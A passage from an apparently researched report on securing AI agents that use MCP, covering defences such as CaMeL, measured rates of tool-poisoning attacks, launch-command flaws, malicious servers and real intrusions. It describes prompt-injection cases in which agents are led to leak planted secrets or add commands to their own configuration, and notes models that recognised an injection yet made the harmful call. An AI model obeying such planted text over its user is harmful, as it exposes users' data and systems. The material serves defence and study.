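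Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published a set of such designs in June 2025, in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. (Luca Beurer-Kellner also co-wrote Invariant's reports on Cursor and GitHub.) The designs share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences.

In one pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. If the agent in the GitHub case had worked this way, it would have planned to fetch the public issues and summarise them. The malicious issue could have distorted the summary, but it couldn't have added a step that opened a private repository. The pattern works less well if the user asks the agent to read the issues and fix whatever they describe, because the right plan then depends on the untrusted text.

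CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, goes further. Their paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds on a two-model arrangement that Willison had proposed in 2023. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document, but an attacker has edited them and replaced Bob's address with their own. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

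1. A planning model sees the user's request and never sees the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and emails it.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the two items. It has no tools, so hidden instructions can't make it send or delete anything. It can still return the attacker's address, and here it does.
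3. A conventional program, the interpreter, runs the plan. It attaches a record to each piece of data, showing where the data came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, and only Bob and a few colleagues may read the document.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks it against a security policy, which says that a document may go only to people already allowed to read it. The attacker's address isn't on the list, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

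The plan alone would not have prevented this leak, because sending an email was a legitimate step and only the address was false. The records and the policy stop it, even though the attacker has completely fooled the second model.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Agents completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL's guarantees and 84% with no protection. The loss of seven percentage points seems modest, but the guarantees depend on the quality of the policies, which somebody has to write for every tool. If the policies are too strict, users get many approval requests and may start approving them without reading them. CaMeL also doesn't prevent an attacker from planting false statements in a document that the agent summarises.

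CaMeL is also harder to use with MCP because it requires information about who may read each piece of data, and MCP's risk labels describe tools, not the documents those tools return. Willison welcomed both papers but said that neither helps people who connect tools themselves, because whoever builds the application has to provide the protection. He saw no safe option for those users except avoiding the trifecta.

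### How often attacks succeed

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, November 2026) is the broadest comparison of agents' resistance to hostile MCP servers. Shaikh and Montaruli, who work at the software monitoring company Dynatrace, combined 18 models with 12 set-ups: 11 frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and one direct connection to the model.

Each agent had access to a legitimate MCP server, which could read and write files and make web requests, and a malicious one, whose tools had poisoned descriptions or results. The researchers planted a secret in a shared folder, gave the agent a harmless task and watched for calls aimed at an address they controlled. They ran 45 attack scenarios on each combination, for a total of 9,720 trials.

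Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the trials that produced a verdict. The choice of model made an enormous difference:

| Model | Successful attacks | Trials with a verdict | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |
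| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

The frameworks added little protection. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of the 12 set-ups, including the direct connection. Two frameworks did better by accident, one because it rejects duplicate tool names and the other because it rarely completed the outgoing call. None of the frameworks inspected tool descriptions for malicious instructions.

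The planted secret verifiably reached the researchers' web server in only 255 trials, or under 3% of those with a verdict. In most of the other trials counted as successes, the agent called a tool on the malicious server and included the attacker's address in the call, but the tool was a dummy that sent nothing on. A real attacker's tool would have received whatever the agent put in the call. The 3% is therefore too low as an estimate of the danger, while the 22.9% success rate includes some cases in which the agent only read a file it should have left alone.

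In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call. Shaikh and Montaruli also tried a simple scanner for suspicious descriptions, which caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine only directed the model to another tool, as honest descriptions often do.

The low rates at the top of the table apply to known attacks. The scenarios came from published techniques and were the same for every model, so newer models may have been trained on similar text. Nobody adjusted an attack after a particular model refused it.

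*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. The study tested seven finished products, five of which did not check tool descriptions for malicious content. Finished products have approval boxes and other controls that bare frameworks lack, so they plausibly differ from one another more than bare frameworks do. But six of the seven clients ran the same model, so although the test can show differences between clients, it can't show that these matter more than differences between models.

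Developers also publish their own figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered tests in which an automated adversary attacked the model while every safeguard was switched on. manveerc reports in *The Prompt Injection Problem* that when the agent was operating a computer, the attacks took it over 8% of the time on the first attempt and 50% of the time with unlimited attempts. In coding tasks the rate was 0.0%. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but the gap between computer use and coding is a reason not to quote one rate for a model as though it applied everywhere.

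### What a low rate means when attackers can try again

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 8% per attempt, an attacker has a 53% chance of succeeding within nine tries and a 98% chance within fifty. At the 0.4% measured for Claude Fable 5, the attacker needs about 173 tries for an even chance. That is a big improvement, but someone who can send messages automatically can easily make that many attempts.

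The independence assumption is almost certainly wrong, and it makes the attacker look too strong. If attempts were independent, unlimited tries against Sonnet 4.6 would have succeeded nearly every time, but the reported figure was 50%. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole experiment twice and got the same verdict in 93.5% of trials. If every trial had carried the same independent 22.9% risk, only about 65% would have matched. Repeating a failed attack word for word therefore gains little, so a persistent attacker has to vary the wording or find a weaker target.

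An attacker can reach many agents with one poisoned page or public issue. If 10,000 agents read it and each has a 0.4% chance of obeying, the attacker can expect about 40 victims. That average holds even if the agents' failures are correlated, but it assumes that a rate measured on poisoned tools also applies to other kinds of text. A single company might tolerate a 0.4% risk if the agent can only misfile a document, but not if it can empty an account.

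David C advises organisations to log tool calls and investigate the ones that fail, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording of a prompt injection right, and failed calls can reveal those attempts.

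## What flaws and malicious servers have been found, and who should fix them

Many of the flaws researchers have found around MCP are mistakes in ordinary program code, which attackers can sometimes exploit without fooling a model. People disagree about whether to blame the developers or the protocol for leading them into these mistakes. In April 2026 this became a public dispute between Anthropic and OX Security, a company that sells software for finding security flaws.

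### The dispute over STDIO

When a client starts a server over the STDIO transport, a configuration entry specifies the program and its arguments, such as Python and myapp.py. MCP's developer kit runs whatever the entry contains. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* points out that the entry could instead be a command to delete every file on the machine. The kit would run the command, then report an error because no MCP server answered.

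This is harmless as long as the machine's owner writes the entry. OX described four ways in which an outsider could get a command into it:

- LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, gave a session token to anyone who asked for one. A visitor could then add an STDIO server through the settings. OX found more than 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet.
- Flowise, a similar tool, permitted only certain programs and stripped out special characters. One permitted program was npx, which runs JavaScript packages, and OX used an npx option that runs any command.
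- In the code editor Windsurf, a prompt injection could make the agent add an entry to its own configuration file, which Windsurf then ran. OX calls this "zero-click", though the victim first has to visit the attacker's site and copy a prompt from it.
- An attacker could publish a malicious server in a public registry and wait for people to install it.

OX also broke into Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory. Letta's web page offered only remote connections, but its servers accepted STDIO entries too. OX intercepted its own "test connection" request, substituted an STDIO entry, and ran commands on Letta's production servers.

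OX Security ran commands on six live platforms, which is strong evidence that real products had the flaw. The larger numbers in its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* are much weaker evidence. The 200,000 is an upper estimate of vulnerable instances, and OX tested far fewer. The download count is even less informative, because a product that uses the kit is exposed only if an outsider can influence the launch command. OX also had a commercial interest and used the same announcement to tell customers that its platform now detects the problem.

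Anthropic declined to change the design. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that the company's only on-the-record comment is the word "expected". OX, describing its exchange with Anthropic, says the company's position is that STDIO is secure by default and developers must sanitise outside input. An article reposted on longform.social says the creators of LangChain and FastMCP, two frameworks that can start MCP servers in the same way, also hold developers responsible.

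The best argument for Anthropic is that STDIO exists to start programs, so a filter would either break legitimate servers or move the attack elsewhere. A software developer made this argument in a comment under Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. An attacker who controls both the launch command and the server can use a harmless command and put the malicious code in the server.

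OX's best argument is that one change to the kit would protect every product that updates, whereas Anthropic's approach relies on every developer handling the risk correctly. MCP's maintainers use the same reasoning to defend having a shared protocol. OX made more than 30 disclosures to individual projects, but when it published, only three of the ten flaws it listed were marked as patched.

OX suggested requiring developers either to set a list of allowed commands in advance or to turn on a setting whose name warns that it is unsafe. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists two more proposals, which are to launch servers only from a manifest and to require registries to check manifests signed by a verified developer.

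Flowise's allowlist failed because it included a program that can run anything. A list of complete commands, including their arguments, would be much harder to get around. It would suit a hosted platform such as Letta, which can decide in advance which servers to run, but not a desktop client whose users choose their own servers. The warning setting seems worth adding even though it would break some existing code. It might have alerted Letta's developers that they were accepting STDIO entries, and Anthropic's argument about filters doesn't apply to it. Neither measure would stop a malicious server that a user installs willingly.

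### Familiar flaws in new software

Other flaws had little to do with STDIO. When the client package mcp-remote asked a malicious server where to send the user to log in, the server could reply with a crafted address that made the user's computer run a command. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) say in *MCP-38* that this flaw, CVE-2025-6514, affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments. MCP's newer authorisation rules would not have prevented it, because the request was legitimate and the flaw was in how the package handled the address it received.

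MCP's official Python SDK also had a flaw, which let malicious servers redirect the login exchange and steal credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). Only the maintainers could fix this at the source, which they did in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0.

The best evidence that MCP leads developers into the same mistake is a flaw called server-side request forgery, in which a server fetches a web address supplied by an agent without checking where it leads. Anyone who can steer the agent can then make the server send requests to systems inside its owner's network. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported in October that five organisations had fixed this flaw in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's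 digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, found all five cases. In May he had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. The five cases partly support his prediction. A tool that fetches pages naturally accepts an address, and its developer may assume the caller is the user's own assistant. But Mohiuddin was looking for the flaw, so his cases can't show how common it is.

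The details also suggest that the individual developers were responsible for the flaws. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content, and only one of them checked the address against a list of approved domains. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an Amazon project that never fetched content from an address supplied by the caller. Google fixed its own server by adding lists of allowed and blocked network addresses, with no change to MCP.

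### Counting vulnerable servers

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (2025), Hasan and colleagues ran automated analysis on the code of 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. Such analysis can't establish whether anyone runs a flawed server or whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

For a much larger census, *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the records of all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026 and scanned the code of the 14,353 whose source was available. Unusually, Kraishan also checked a sample of 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, and judged only 56% of them to be real. For command injection, where an outsider's input runs as a command on the server, Kraishan judged only 7 of 42 to be real.

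The scanner found a serious weakness in 11.1% of servers, or about 7.6% after correction for false alarms. Most of these servers had settings that could leave them open to the network, such as disabled authentication. The corrected figure is not directly comparable to Hasan and colleagues' 7.2%, because the two scanners looked for different things and nobody has applied Kraishan's correction to the earlier figure.

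Estimates of tool poisoning differ much more. Kraishan's scanner found none in 14,353 servers, while Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026) reported signs of it in 47 of 414. A scanner will flag some honest descriptions if it is broad and miss disguised attacks if it is narrow. None of these figures is a count of malicious servers. Still, Kraishan's result suggests that crude poisoning, of the sort Invariant Labs published, is rare in the official registry.

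Padilla tested live servers instead of reading code. Over four scans in July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet and tested 414 in depth. Of those, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth login.

Some of the 91.8% used a fixed token or an API key instead, so not all of them were open to anyone. The sample also leans towards weakly protected servers, since Padilla could not test those that rejected every probe. A more informative figure is the number of servers that let callers use their tools with no credential, which was 106 of 464 (23%) in one scan. Some of those 106 may offer only public data and so may not need a login.

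The 687 tools that advertised running commands on the host without a login are harder to excuse. Padilla identified them mainly from their names and descriptions, so it isn't clear how many ran in a sandbox where an intruder could do little damage. Padilla also verified 68 reportable vulnerabilities by hand, including an SQL injection through a document collection's search tool.

Padilla worked alone, and the 640 servers are a small share of the 21,000 or more that the scanning company Censys had detected by May. Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 41.6% were gone three days later. Padilla treats this as a sign of careless deployment, but it also means the sample probably includes many experiments that never had a real user.

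### Servers that change under the same name

Kraishan's census also followed servers over time. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51% had changed their description, packages or address. In 41%, at least one change left every identifier in the registry the same. The most common change was a rewritten description, which is usually innocent.

A change of address is potentially more serious. Kraishan found that 370 servers had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. Kraishan considers most of these "surely routine migrations", but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Of the servers that changed at all, at least half had done so by the day after their first version, so a review at installation could be out of date almost immediately.

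The census could not detect a classic rug pull, because the official registry doesn't record the tools a server offers or their descriptions. Kraishan recommends that the registry start recording both, and that clients ask for consent again when a server moves to a new host.

### Malicious servers and the registries that list them

Postmark-mcp, a package for sending email, was the first malicious MCP server known to have reached real users. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every message to an outside address. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* reported 1,500 downloads a week, though that figure doesn't show how many users were affected. Koi, the security company that discovered the malicious server, said it was the world's first such discovery, a claim relayed in CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2025), a daily bulletin from Austria's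 computer emergency team.

The theft needed no prompt injection, because the server already handled the emails. Comparing tool descriptions would not have caught it if the description stayed the same. Pinning the package to an earlier version would have protected existing users until they chose to update.

Registries could check servers before listing them, but few seem to do so. When OX submitted a trial malicious server to 11 registries, nine accepted it, though the trial did not show whether users would install it. In October 2026, OX reported finding no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 indexed servers, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Some entries pointed to expired domains, which a stranger might be able to buy.

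The official registry records a server's description, packages and network address, and anyone can publish to it. According to Kraishan, it largely lacks the protections that older package registries built up over a decade, such as signatures, proof of where a package was built, and automatic checks for malware. Kraishan also found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses in its code, so popularity is a poor substitute for these protections.

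Attackers can also buy or fake popularity. In late November 2026, the security company Apiiro described two fake MCP servers on GitHub that claimed to help traders on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 1,222 of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the operation's repositories appeared to belong to a farm of accounts created in batches. One of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run.

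Once a user had downloaded one of these fake servers and pointed an agent at it, the malware started before the agent's first tool call, so a prompt to approve tool calls would have appeared too late to stop it. One component replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers' own. Those addresses had received about $49,900, but the fake servers may account for only part of that because the same malware had spread through an earlier campaign. Apiiro did not publish a count of victims.

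### Attacks in the wild

In autumn 2025, the internet monitoring company GreyNoise ran decoy MCP servers and saw no attacks designed for MCP, according to mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025). But Techzine reported that decoys run by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign to find and sell access to exposed AI systems. That total covers both language models and MCP servers.

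The best-documented attacks since then have targeted LiteLLM, a gateway that holds an organisation's keys for several AI providers. LiteLLM lets users test an MCP configuration before saving it, and the test runs the configuration's launch command. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers submitting a Python script as the command. The script installed a cryptocurrency miner and then answered as a genuine MCP server would, so the test appeared to succeed. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

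OX had warned about this weakness. According to OX, LiteLLM had patched a different flaw of the same type, which supports OX's argument that fixing one product at a time leaves gaps. But an allowlist of program names would not have stopped the attack if it permitted Python, which many MCP servers require.

Wiz observed attacks on decoys, while Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a real LiteLLM gateway and judged it consistent with the same flaw. The intruders copied keys from the gateway's memory and database, installed a cryptocurrency miner, and left themselves a way back in. Both companies sell products that protect such systems, but they describe the same method of attack.

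The clearest case of harm to an MCP operator's customers occurred at Mittwald, a German web host whose MCP server let customers manage their websites through an AI assistant. An attacker first probed the server on 21 October 2026 and broke in on 27 October, according to the timeline in Cornelißen (2026, *Mittwald*). This first attack compromised 56 customer projects. The company noticed on 4 November and shut the server down, but a second attack followed on the night before 12 November.

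It was unclear whether the flaw lay in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP libraries (Martin, 2026, *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*). Mittwald's managing director suspected that the attacker had used AI, but the only evidence he gave was the attack's speed, and an ordinary script can be just as fast.

LangFlow still had a session-token flaw months after OX reported it in January 2026. In October, IBM disclosed that an anonymous request could still obtain an administrator's session, which an attacker could use to run code through LangFlow's MCP tools. Trent (2026) reports in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that earlier fixes shortened the tokens' life but did not stop LangFlow from issuing them. Version 1.13.0 turned automatic login off by default. As of early November, nobody had publicly confirmed an attack using the new flaws,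 though criminals had used an older LangFlow flaw to spread ransomware.

Prompt injection is a small part of these reports. Wiz inferred from the behavior of exposed agents that attackers had sent them prompts to make them run commands, and some of these attacks ended with a cryptocurrency miner on the machine. But the attackers prompted the agents directly instead of planting text for them to find. Shen and colleagues describe a theft from private GitHub repositories as a real incident, but their account closely resembles Invariant's demonstration.

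Successful thefts through prompt injection may go unnoticed. In Invariant's GitHub demonstration, a log of the agent's calls would have looked like ordinary work. A cryptocurrency miner is easier to notice because it uses a lot of computing power and connects to suspicious addresses.
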